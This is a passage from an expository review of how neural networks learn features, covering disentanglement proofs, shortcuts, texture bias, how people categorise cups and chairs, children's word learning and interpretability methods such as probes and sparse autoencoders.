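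Without the true factors, nobody could have picked out the good networks. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a network reconstructed its pictures, did not reliably identify them. Settings that worked on one collection beat a random choice on another only 59 per cent of the time, even when the same score was used for both. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer report covering over 14,000 networks and eight collections, reached the same conclusion.

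The study also cast doubt on the idea that separating the factors makes new tasks easier to learn. If it did, a classifier built on better-separated features should need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues compared each classifier's accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and found that better-separated features did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed. They warn against reading too much into this result, because few of their networks had separated the factors well.

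### Time, groups and single changes

Information beyond a pile of separate pictures can break the tie. Suppose the cups come past on a conveyor belt. The potter changes height slowly, so neighbouring cups have a correlation of 0.9 in height, but their handles have a correlation of only 0.1. Comparing *u* for one cup with *v* for the next gives a covariance of

−0.48 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = −0.384

For the true factors, the same comparison gives zero. The order of the cups therefore distinguishes them from the rotated pair, even though both factors are Gaussian. If the correlation between neighbouring cups were the same for height as for handle size, the two terms would cancel and the order would no longer distinguish the pairs.

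An early proof for nonlinear mixing also required the factors to behave differently over time. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe later proofs that drop this requirement if each factor depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The learner then recovers each factor except for its direction and a stretching of its scale.

Known groups can help identify the right features, just as time can. Two potteries might make cups that vary equally in height, but with a handle-size variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. In the second pottery the covariance of *u* and *v* is −0.48 + 0.48 × 4 = 1.44, so *u* and *v* are no longer independent, but height and handle size still are.

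In the nonlinear case, the proof takes the logarithm of a picture's probability in each pottery. Part of this logarithm depends on how factors turn into pictures, which is the same in every pottery, so subtracting one pottery's logarithm from another's removes that part. This leaves a weighted sum of simple functions of the factors, one function for each factor. Each subtraction gives an equation, and the equations can be solved for these functions if there are more potteries than factors and the potteries differ enough. The solution may contain only the square of a factor, in which case a learner could tell how far a handle's size was from average but not whether it was larger or smaller.

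Paired examples and interventions give more direct evidence. If the potter remakes a cup with a handle one standard deviation larger, *s* rises by 1 and *h* doesn't change, while *u* rises by 0.6 and *v* by 0.8. A learner that knows that only one factor has changed can reject the rotated pair, because both *u* and *v* changed. Locatello and colleagues name grouped examples, interaction with objects and temporal structure as promising approaches. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the learner isn't told which factor someone has changed.

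### What labels add

The networks that recognise cups usually do have extra information, the objects' names. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that names can be enough to recover the factors up to a linear map, meaning that each factor is a weighted sum of the network's features.

Their theorem concerns networks trained with cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct name. It assumes that the factors behind each picture form a point *z* on a sphere. Each class has a centre on the sphere, and its members scatter around that centre in a pattern like a bell curve, with the same spread for every class. The theorem also assumes that different points produce different pictures.

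When all classes are equally common, the logarithm of the true odds that a picture shows a cup rather than a bowl is then

κ (centre of cups − centre of bowls) · z

where κ measures how tightly the members cluster and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The network computes its own log odds in the same form, from its outgoing weights and its features *f*(x):

β (weights for "cup" − weights for "bowl") · f(x)

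Here β is a scaling number that training also adjusts. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two expressions agree for every pair of classes. If there are enough classes and their centres are spread out, this agreement forces the features to be a linear function of the factors. Two factors require at least three classes. A network that only sorts cups from bowls has one equation to satisfy, which determines only one direction.

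A linear map can include a rotation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any one feature will be height. It rules out the curved scramblings but doesn't determine whether the system learns (*h*, *s*) or (*u*, *v*). That may be good enough for transfer, since a simple readout can undo the mixing.

In simulations that fitted the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the true factors. The figure fell to 82 per cent with 20 factors, and to 66 per cent when members of a class were packed very tightly around its centre. When the simulations broke the assumption about how members scatter, the figure was 99.6 per cent in one case and 85 per cent in another.

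Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the objects in artificial images, then looked for factors that the labels did not include. For toy cars, the readout's estimate of the camera's elevation correlated with the true value at 0.15 when it used the pixels, and at 0.78 or 0.87, depending on the type of network, when it used the learned features. So a network that learns to ignore viewpoint when it classifies a car may still retain usable information about it. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also contained readable information about most of the properties that human annotators had marked, though these properties are unlikely to be the true factors behind the photographs.

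### Many tasks at once

Naming is only one kind of task. Someone who handles cups also has to judge whether one will fit under the coffee machine, hold enough soup or suit a large hand. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) tests how making many such judgments about the same objects affects a network's features.

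Johnston and Fusi used objects with five factors. A separate network first scrambled these factors into a tangled code with close to 200 dimensions. The main network took this code as input and learned a number of yes-or-no tasks. Each task was defined by a random flat boundary through the space of factors, much like deciding whether 0.6 times the height plus 0.8 times the handle size is above a certain value. To test the learned features, Johnston and Fusi fitted a linear readout on one half of the factor space and applied it to the other half. This tests transfer. Passing a stricter version, in which the readout must give the exact value of a factor, is also evidence of recovery.

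With a single task, the features collapsed onto one line and lost most other information. Transfer improved as the researchers added tasks. With eight tasks, a new yes-or-no judgment carried over to the untrained half with over 90 per cent accuracy. With nine, the readout explained over 80 per cent of the variance in a factor's value in that half, although training had never supplied those values.

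A lazy network could have solved the tasks while keeping its features much as they were, because the tangled input already let a linear readout perform them well. Johnston and Fusi explain the improvement by the overlap between tasks. However many tasks there are, their answers all depend on the same five factors, so strengthening those five directions helps with every task.

The tasks therefore have to be related to the factors. When the researchers divided the factor space into a grid and labeled each box "yes" or "no" at random, the network did not recover the factors, because learning one such task barely helps with the next. Adding unrelated tasks to related ones did only moderate harm. With 15 related tasks, the features still transferred well when the network also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks.

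*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a related result for systems that receive several noisy observations of the same object. Suppose such a system gives the correct probability for each of its tasks, and there are at least as many tasks as factors, with boundaries that together cover every direction in the factor space. Then its internal state must contain the best estimate of the factors that the observations allow. With common output functions, a linear readout can extract that estimate almost exactly.

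Noise is essential to the proof, because it makes the probability that a cup lies on one side of a boundary depend on its distance from that boundary. Suppose one look at a cup gives its height and handle size, each with a typical error of 1 cm. The system gives an 84 per cent chance that the height is above 10 cm. That corresponds to one standard deviation, or 1 cm, so its estimate of the height must be 11 cm. It also gives a 97.7 per cent chance that 0.6 × height + 0.8 × handle size is above 9 cm. That corresponds to two standard deviations, so the sum must be 11 cm and the handle 5.5 cm. Without noise, both probabilities would have been 100 per cent, and they would have shown only which side of each boundary the cup is on.

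In experiments with two factors, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a readout on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The readout explained 96 per cent of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97 per cent for a readout fitted on the whole space. Noisier training lowered accuracy on the training tasks but improved transfer. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did well once the number of tasks matched the number of factors.

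Individual units in these networks usually responded to both height and handle size. The features were right in the sense that each factor had its own direction in the network's state, but looking for a single "height unit" would have missed them.

These proofs describe what a network must contain if it performs its tasks as well as possible, but they do not show that gradient descent will reach that performance. Vafidis and colleagues partly address this by showing that a system's errors on different tasks average out as the number of tasks grows, provided the errors are independent.

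### Shortcuts and invisible cues

Labels can also lead a network to a feature that works only in the training data. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites a well-known case in which a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The snow is a shortcut, since it predicts the label but does not make an animal a wolf. Freiesleben also mentions a network that relied on gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women.

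Suppose 80 of 100 cups and 5 of 100 bowls have a handle, while 95 of the cups and 10 of the bowls stand on a kitchen table. A system trained on photographs of them could learn to rely on the table as a shortcut, because it separates cups from bowls better than the handle does. If someone then photographs the same objects on warehouse shelves, the shortcut no longer works, although the handles still distinguish most of the cups from the bowls.

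| Rule for calling something a cup | Accuracy in kitchen photographs | Accuracy in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| It has a handle | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| It stands on a table | 92.5% | 50% |

A network trained on the kitchen photographs tends to identify cups by the table under them. Testing on more photographs from the same kitchens won't reveal the mistake, because the table predicts the label there too. The presence of a table is a real factor in how the photograph came about, so detecting it is compatible with recovery, but using it to name the cup fails at transfer. According to Freiesleben, engineers can often prevent such errors by altering the training images or choosing more representative ones, which here means photographing cups and bowls in the same places.

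Networks do not rely on shortcuts alone. Freiesleben points out that engineers routinely adapt networks trained on one task to another task using little new data, which would not work if all the networks' features depended on accidental patterns in the first dataset.

Some features transfer well but are not ones that people use. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. In one famous case, a network labelled a panda a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint to see. Weighted sums help explain how such small changes can have this effect. In a picture with 9,216 pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.004 is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. If every weight has a size of 0.1, shifting each pixel by that amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative,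 raises the total by about 3.7.

According to Freiesleben, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of the features behind such errors are reliable predictors in natural images, including new ones. An example might be a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore because the shape is easier to see. Such a feature transfers to new images and fails only in not matching the features people use, so the errors don't prove that it is junk.

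Freiesleben accepts this but thinks adversarial examples also show that a network can have useful features and still give them the wrong relative weight. Even if the network classifies a patch of fur as gibbon-like, the animal's shape should count for more.

### What became of the texture bias

The best-known claim about which features networks use is that they rely more on texture than on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People tended to classify the images by shape, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks were inherently biased towards texture.

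Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several problems with this test. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more of it to detect. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. And the cue a network follows when forced to choose between shape and texture may not be the one it needs most in ordinary pictures.

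Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall outline, or used a 6-by-6 grid to break up the parts as well. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 kinds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

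| | Outline shuffled | Parts shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

For the ResNet50 with basic training, a standard convolutional network, performance fell most when shuffling broke up the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as a handle or the curve of a rim, and have no inherent texture bias.

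The result is less decisive than the title suggests. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling on the finer grid removed over 80 per cent of the shape, so smoothing would be expected to do less damage. Comparing people and networks on the same treatment avoids this problem. Without fine texture, the network with basic training lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 per cent. The network therefore depended on texture more than people did, although it depended on local shape even more.

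With a modern training procedure that used more varied images, the same ResNet50 design kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when the parts of each image were shuffled, up from 28 per cent. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work by Katherine Hermann and others, who traced the texture bias mainly to training objectives and to how researchers altered the training images.

Size doesn't explain the pattern in this table, although the larger models tend to have results closer to people's. ViT has about 87 million weights, three times as many as ConvNeXtV2, and did no better when the parts were shuffled. CLIP ViT is the same size as ViT, and of these networks it came closest to people on every treatment, including the removal of colour. It had learned from images paired with text, which Burgert and colleagues suggest steers a network towards what a picture is about.

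A preference for shape does not suit every kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on medical and satellite images, the medical networks relied more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. A field, for example, has a typical surface but may have no typical outline. Burgert and colleagues also cite work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a network would perform on new images, so sharing people's preference for shape does not guarantee that a network will perform well on them.

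### Conditions with and without proof

The proofs concern recovery, which can in turn help transfer. None of them shows that a network will end up with the features people use. Under their further technical assumptions, they support the following conditions:

- If the pictures are weighted sums of independent factors, the factors must be non-Gaussian, or the learner must have extra information such as their order in time.
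- If the mixing is nonlinear, the factors must vary enough over time or between known groups.
- If the learner has only class names, there must be enough well-spread classes, with members scattered around their centres in the assumed way. This yields the factors up to a linear map.
- If the learner has several tasks and noisy observations, it needs at least as many suitable tasks as factors and must give accurate probabilities for all of them.

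Other conditions rest on experiments:

- Training on several related tasks improves transfer to unfamiliar combinations of factors, even alongside many unrelated tasks.
- More noise during training can improve that transfer further.
- Varied and representative training images make shortcuts less likely.
- Modern training procedures, and training on images with text, bring a network's reliance on shape and texture closer to that of people.

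## Can cup and chair be learned from how things look?

A network that identifies cups by the kitchen table under them is using a shortcut, because the table is not what makes something a cup. If a chair is a chair because people sit on it, its shape is a shortcut too. Shape is a far more dependable shortcut than the table, since a thing needs a raised, fairly flat surface to be comfortable to sit on, but it is still only a sign that the thing is a chair. So whether visual features could ever be the right ones depends on what makes something a cup or a chair.

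Cups and chairs are artefacts, things that people make for a purpose. Suppose an old chair has become too weak to sit on and now serves as a bedside table. On the account associated with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, a thing belongs to a kind if it shares enough features with typical members, so the old chair is probably still a chair. If a thing's kind depends on its function, the old chair is now a table, and an upturned crate that people sit on is a chair. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that it depends on what the maker intended. In that case the old chair is still a chair because a carpenter meant it to be one, and would have been one even if it had never looked like a chair or held anyone's weight.

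Rosch's account is the only one of the three on which an object's appearance can help make it a chair, and even there other features count too. On the other two accounts, appearance is evidence of whatever else makes the object a chair.

### When looks, use and history disagree

An object's looks, use and history usually go together, so Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, invented objects in which these conflicted. They told 320 students in Leuven about a secluded community whose members had adapted things to new uses. Each object mixed the properties of two similar kinds, such as tie and scarf or vase and carafe. For example, a building might look just like a church and now host occasional Christian services, although its builders had intended it as an art gallery. The students had to say whether it was a church.

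| What fitted the kind | Students who said yes | Prediction from adding the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Current use, original purpose and looks | 95% | 95% |
| Current use and original purpose | 84% | 89% |
| Current use and looks | 79% | 78% |
| Current use only | 59% | 62% |
| Original purpose and looks | 41% | 41% |
| Original purpose only | 30% | 25% |
| Looks only | 11% | 13% |
| None of them | 7% | 6% |

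The last column comes from a simple sum. Hampton and colleagues converted each percentage into a position on a bell curve, as in the formula for d′, and found that current use shifted this position by 1.89 on average, original purpose by 0.91 and looks by 0.45. Halving these numbers, because each property can count for or against, gives

score = 0.05 ± 0.95 ± 0.46 ± 0.23

with a plus for each property that fits and a minus for each that doesn't. An object that fits only in its current use scores 0.05 + 0.95 − 0.46 − 0.23 = 0.31, which corresponds to 62 per cent. The students' judgments therefore came close to a weighted sum of separate features, though looks mattered somewhat more when the current use also fitted.

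People tended to judge that a plant or animal belonged to neither species when its looks or offspring did not fit its other properties. When an artefact's original purpose did not fit, they were, if anything, more likely to judge that it was both kinds of thing. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people expect a hidden cause to tie together an animal's properties but not an artefact's.

These results are a problem for Bloom, since on his view original purpose should have outweighed everything else. Hampton and colleagues suggest that the intention that counts is the most recent designer's, so people who turn a church into a gallery make it a new kind of thing. This also fits an older finding by the psychologist Frank Keil, in which children agreed that a metal coffee pot hammered into a bird feeder was no longer a coffee pot. But it doesn't explain why looks still made a difference when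 both functions fitted.

The size of each effect depends on how the objects are described. Hampton and colleagues had given current use less emphasis and original purpose more, because in their earlier studies current use dominated and appearance had no reliable effect. Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson got nearly the opposite result in 1992. Their participants accepted 58 per cent of objects with a normal appearance and an unusual function, but only 25 per cent with an unusual appearance and a normal function. These studies don't establish a fixed ranking of appearance, current use and original purpose, but they all rule out the view that appearance alone decides.

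Suppose a building was built as a church and still looks like one, but is now used only as an art gallery. A system that sorts by looks would call it a church, whereas the students said that only 41 per cent of objects like this belonged to their original category. The system would rarely be wrong in an ordinary kitchen, where nearly everything that looks like a cup is also used as one.

### Cups that become bowls

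People can give vessels of the same shape different names depending on what the vessels contain. In the early 1970s the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels, and Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's course handout *Sémantique distributionnelle* reproduces some of his results. As the vessels became wider relative to their depth, people switched from calling them cups to calling them bowls. People were also more inclined to call a vessel a bowl when it contained food.

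The rule from the toy case, "height ÷ width greater than 1", uses the same kind of proportion, but Labov's results count against any sharp threshold. They also show that the boundary between cup and bowl depends on what the vessel contains. If a vessel is a cup when empty and a bowl when it holds food, no feature of its shape can explain both names. A feature of the whole picture could, because the food is visible. The learner would be using a visible sign of what the vessel is for.

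Some scholars still think that a definition can capture all this. In *Cups and mugs*, Wierzbicka (1984) tried to prove it by defining the names of simple artefacts, which Fodor thought nearly impossible. *On Cups*, an essay on four such descriptions, including hers and Labov's, points out that they cover only cups for tea or coffee. The Oxford English Dictionary also lists acorn cups and bra cups. Nobody made the acorn cup or drinks from it, so neither intention nor function explains its name, which presumably comes from its shape.

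Children seem to begin with looks and add function later. In Andersen's *Cups and glasses*, children aged 3 to 12 named and sorted 25 drinking vessels. Older children relied less on perceptual properties and more on functional ones. Andersen had expected the younger children to draw sharp boundaries using one or two visible properties, and to learn only later that the boundaries are vague.

### How children come to rely on shape

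When someone points at a cup and says "cup", a child has little evidence of what the word means. Soja (1987), in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, notes that it could just as well mean a kitchen object, something with a flat bottom, the liquid inside, or red.

Children narrow the choice partly by favouring shape. In a task that Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones introduced in 1988, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax", and asks which other objects are daxes. Two- and three-year-olds tend to choose objects of the same shape. *Developmental changes in visual object recognition between 18 and 24 months* (Pereira and Smith, 2009) reviews evidence that this shape bias is weaker in younger children and appears when a child can say 50 to 150 object names. Teaching children to attend to shape makes their vocabulary grow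 faster, so the bias is probably not just a by-product of knowing more words.

Real chairs are not all identical in shape, as laboratory daxes can be, so a child who expects chairs to be chair-shaped still has to learn what that shape is. Pereira and Smith tested this on 64 children, most of them between one and a half and two and a half years old. The children heard a name and picked one of three objects. Some objects were detailed toys, and some were the same kinds of toy covered in clay and black paint, which hid colour and texture but kept most of the shape. Others were "caricatures" made from an average of four plain foam solids.

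Children who could say more than 150 object names recognised all three versions equally well. Those with smaller vocabularies did as well with the black toys as with the detailed ones, so they did not need colour and texture. They did worse with the caricatures, and children with 50 words or fewer were not reliably better than chance.

In a second experiment, with 92 children, Pereira and Smith made some models with the right solids in the right arrangement and others with the wrong shape. They painted details such as a face or wheels on half of the models. Children with the smallest vocabularies did better than chance only when the painted details were present, whether or not the overall shape was right. Children with the largest vocabularies did best when the overall shape was right.

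The foam solids resemble Biederman's, and children became able to recognise objects from them at about the time they learned names. This supports the suspicion that adults who recognise objects by such parts learned to do so. Recognition of the unpainted models correlated more strongly with vocabulary (0.75) than with age (0.58), but these correlations don't show whether learning names sharpens the perception of shape, whether perceiving shape helps children learn names, or whether something else causes both.

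### Learning names from a child's view

Researchers can use a neural network to test how much a learner could get from images and speech alone. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1 per cent of his waking life and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

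Their network turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and compares the two lists to get a similarity *s*. Training raises the similarity of frames and utterances that occurred together, relative to pairs that did not. For one frame the loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(s of the true pair / τ) ÷ sum of exp(s / τ) over all the utterances ]

where τ controls how sharply the network separates the pairs. Suppose τ is 0.07 and there are only two utterances. If a frame showing a cup has a similarity of 0.5 to "drink from your cup", which the child heard at that moment, and 0.4 to "kick the ball", the true pair gets 81 per cent of the total and the loss is 0.21. Widening the gap to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.06. No one tells the network which word matters or what in the picture the word refers to.

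In the main test, the network received a single word and four frames from the child's videos, and had to pick the frame that showed what the word named. It was correct on 61.6 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The 22 words included "chair" but not "cup". CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled which utterances went with which frames before training, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent. When they left the visual part of the network at its random starting weights, it fell to 38 per cent, so most of the learning depended on trained visual features.

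The network did badly on "hand" and "toy". People mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked "hand" to sand. Toys look very different from one another, and the network generally did worse on words whose examples varied more. Toys may vary so much because the word describes what an object is for.

Photographs of single objects on a white background were harder for the network. Its accuracy across 64 kinds of object, including bowls, chairs and stools, was 34.7 per cent. It scored above 50 per cent on 16 kinds and above chance on another 42.

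Two follow-up studies used more data. In one of them, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) trained separate networks on videos from three children and tested each network on 41 kinds of thing. The best accuracies for the three children were 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

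*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network picked the right photograph for 60 common objects 81.6 per cent of the time, but its visual features came from about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks with visual features learned from the children's videos did better than chance but far worse than the best network. With category labels, both sets of features could be used to sort the test photographs almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in linking words to things in the clutter of a child's view.

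Only a small part of the speech was useful for this. About 10 per cent of utterances referred to something visible in the frame according to an automatic check, and about 16 per cent according to human ratings. Training the best network only on the utterances that passed the check raised its accuracy to 88.8 per cent.

Frank and colleagues do not offer their networks as models of how children learn. One-year-olds have been awake for longer than all the videos put together, yet they know few of the test words. They then learn much faster than the networks do. Children may also benefit from seeing the same things repeatedly. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) found that, across 87 mealtimes, a few individual objects made up much of what infants saw of cups, bowls and chairs.

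These studies show that a learner can link many names to things from sight and speech. They cannot show whether it has learned "chair" as a shape or as something to sit on, because the test pictures show ordinary chairs, which fit both descriptions. The speech also carries information beyond how things look. If adults call a vessel a bowl because it holds soup, a network that learns from their words learns that distinction wherever it is visible.

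### Starting from what things are for

Some researchers have instead started with an object's function and worked out its appearance from that. In *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, Winston, Katz and colleagues (1983) thought it was easier to tell a computer what a cup is for than what it looks like. They gave their program a functional description of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel, and told it about other objects that meet one of these requirements.

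| Requirement | Familiar object | Physical property that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Brick | Flat bottom |
| Liftable | Suitcase | Light, with a handle |
| Open vessel | Bowl | Hollow that faces upwards |

When the program received a description of a particular cup, it used these explanations to work out why the object could serve as one. It kept the properties used in the explanation and dropped the rest, such as colour. It could therefore learn from a single example, whereas a network trained on labelled examples needs many of them to learn that colour is irrelevant. But the resulting rule required a handle, so it missed paper cups until someone supplied another example of a liftable thing. People also had to supply the program's functional description, much as they had to supply catalogues of parts for earlier systems.

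Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, applied a similar idea to images. Their program looks for an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object allows someone to do. It tests where a human figure could sit in a three-dimensional model of a room. According to *Predicting Functional Regions* (2013), it learns this by fitting a sitting skeleton to models of chairs.

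Grabner and colleagues report that this approach needs very few training examples and also works well for benches and sofas. Recognizing other kinds of seats helps a robot find somewhere for a person to sit, but it is a disadvantage when the robot has to fetch a chair. A stool is also a seat, but it lacks a chair's back, a difference that is easy to see. Grabner and colleagues therefore combine function with appearance.

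### Does the learner have to act?

Winston's program got its knowledge of function from descriptions and Grabner's got it from a simulated body, so neither used a real cup or chair. Hampton's students also learned what each unfamiliar object was for by reading about it, though they could draw on a lifetime of handling ties and vases. So a learner can use facts about function without using the objects itself, if someone else supplies those facts.

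Action also produces better data. When a child picks up a cup and turns it, the viewpoint changes while the cup stays the same. Seeing one thing change at a time helps a learner separate the factors behind a picture. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network benefited indirectly from this, because the child whose view it was trained on had chosen where to look and what to play with. The network could not run experiments of its own.

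Acting on objects also reveals properties that a picture hides. A cup with a cracked base can look sound until someone fills it, and a plaster chair can look like a wooden one. Filling the cup or lifting the chair is a quick and reliable way to find out. But a system could also learn about the leak without acting, from a camera that records the puddle when somebody else pours or from people who say that the cup leaks.

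An object's original purpose is harder to learn, whether by looking at the object or by using it. A potter could make two identical clay cylinders, one as a cup and the other as a pot for pens. If Bloom is right, they are different kinds of thing from the start. Someone who drinks from both learns no more about which is the cup than someone who only looks at them, though the potter could tell them.

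## Do trained networks contain the features people use?

A network could sort cups as accurately as a person while using none of the same features. To check for shared features, researchers can look inside the network or compare its judgments with people's on a task that measures more than accuracy.

Freiesleben proposes that a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept (coactivation) and if removing or altering it changes how the network uses the concept in its predictions (functional role). The part can be a single unit, a group of units, or a pattern across many units. Freiesleben means "represent" in the sense in which the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, so meeting both conditions does not show whether the part is about cups in the philosophers' sense.

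### Probes, removal and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first is 1 when an object has a handle and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the object is on a kitchen table. The "cup" output copies the second unit, so the network uses the kitchen table as a shortcut, and handles don't affect the output. The table below shows what three common methods would reveal about the first unit.

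| Method | What researchers do | Result for the handle unit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Find a weighted sum of the hidden units that predicts a property | It predicts handles perfectly |
| Ablation | Set the unit to zero and run the network again | The "cup" output stays the same |
| Concept vector | Shift the hidden state slightly in the direction that a probe found | The "cup" output stays the same |

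The handle unit passes the first test but fails the second. A probe alone can address only the first. Baker and colleagues point out that a probe also builds in the researcher's choice of property and the assumption that a weighted sum is a usable format. The readout that recovered the camera elevation for a toy car was a probe, so it did not show that the network used the elevation to name the car.

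Ablation, by contrast, can show that a network uses a unit but not what the unit detects. Removing a unit might make a network worse at naming cups even if the unit detects the tables that cups often sit on. Ablation can also miss a unit that matters, because other units may do the same job.

Concept vectors combine the two tests. Researchers collect pictures with and without some property, such as stripes, and record how one layer of the network responds to them. They then fit a linear boundary between the two sets of responses. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and the researchers check whether shifting the layer's response in that direction changes the output. Freiesleben reports that this method, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, showed that an image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. He takes such results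 as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. But poorly chosen examples can produce a vector for the wrong property. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, a vector meant for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange". The method also can't discover features that people lack, since somebody has to supply examples of them.

Sparse autoencoders, the method that Stecher and colleagues used to follow Pythia's features through training, need no such examples. They rewrite a hidden state *h* as a sum of directions from their dictionary:

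h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Training commonly minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the total of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. The penalty keeps most of these amounts at zero. Suppose two units have the values 3 and 4. Describing each unit separately gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7. If the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), the same state is 5 times that direction, so the total is 5. The second description therefore has a lower penalty, and it treats a pattern across both units as one feature.

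Researchers then address the first test by looking at the inputs that activate the feature. For the second test, they have to change the feature. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a well-known demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its language models to an artificially high level, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes about, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary levels. In the smaller Pythia model, for instance, removing the more recognisable of the lasting features hardly affected the model's predictions.

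A concept may also need more than one direction. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam of the AI company Goodfire, describes a newer method that represents a rabbit in a vision model by a few dimensions together, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A dictionary of single directions would tend to split such a concept into pieces.

### One unit per concept, or one concept per unit?

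Freiesleben examined the evidence that image classifiers have a separate unit for each concept and found it weak. If every concept had its own unit, looking for patterns across units would be unnecessary.

Some of the evidence comes from activation maximisation, in which researchers adjust the pixels of an arbitrary image by gradient descent until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like a cat, they conclude that the unit detects cats. But when Chris Olah and colleagues applied the method to one unit several times, with slightly different settings, the images seemed to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Images made this way are also unlike the network's usual inputs, and they don't show what the unit contributes to the output.

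Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is more systematic. People outline the objects, parts and materials in a collection of pictures, and researchers compare the outlines with the regions where a unit is most active. Their score is

overlap score = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the outline and the active region each cover 100 pixels, the unit passes when they share only 8 (8 ÷ 192 = 0.042). Even the best examples scored no more than about 0.30, which means that a little under half of each region overlaps the other if the two are the same size.

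In ResNet, the network with the best results, only a small fraction of the units matched any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts had no matching unit. Other concepts had many, with up to 37 for "aeroplane".

The matches were still better than chance. When Bau and colleagues rotated the units' responses, replacing each unit with a mixture of several units, the number of matches fell. So individual units line up with human concepts to some extent, and more than arbitrary directions in the same feature space do.

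The second test gave mixed results. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy for the affected kind of object by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm, but that doesn't follow. If each unit added 1 to an "aeroplane" score, and a score of 20 were enough for the network to recognise an aeroplane, removing any one unit would make no difference, but removing all 37 would leave the network unable to recognise aeroplanes.

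Networks don't need dedicated units to perform well either. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the loss that either encouraged units to respond to particular classes or discouraged them from doing so. Encouraging it made the networks less accurate, and discouraging it sometimes made them more accurate.

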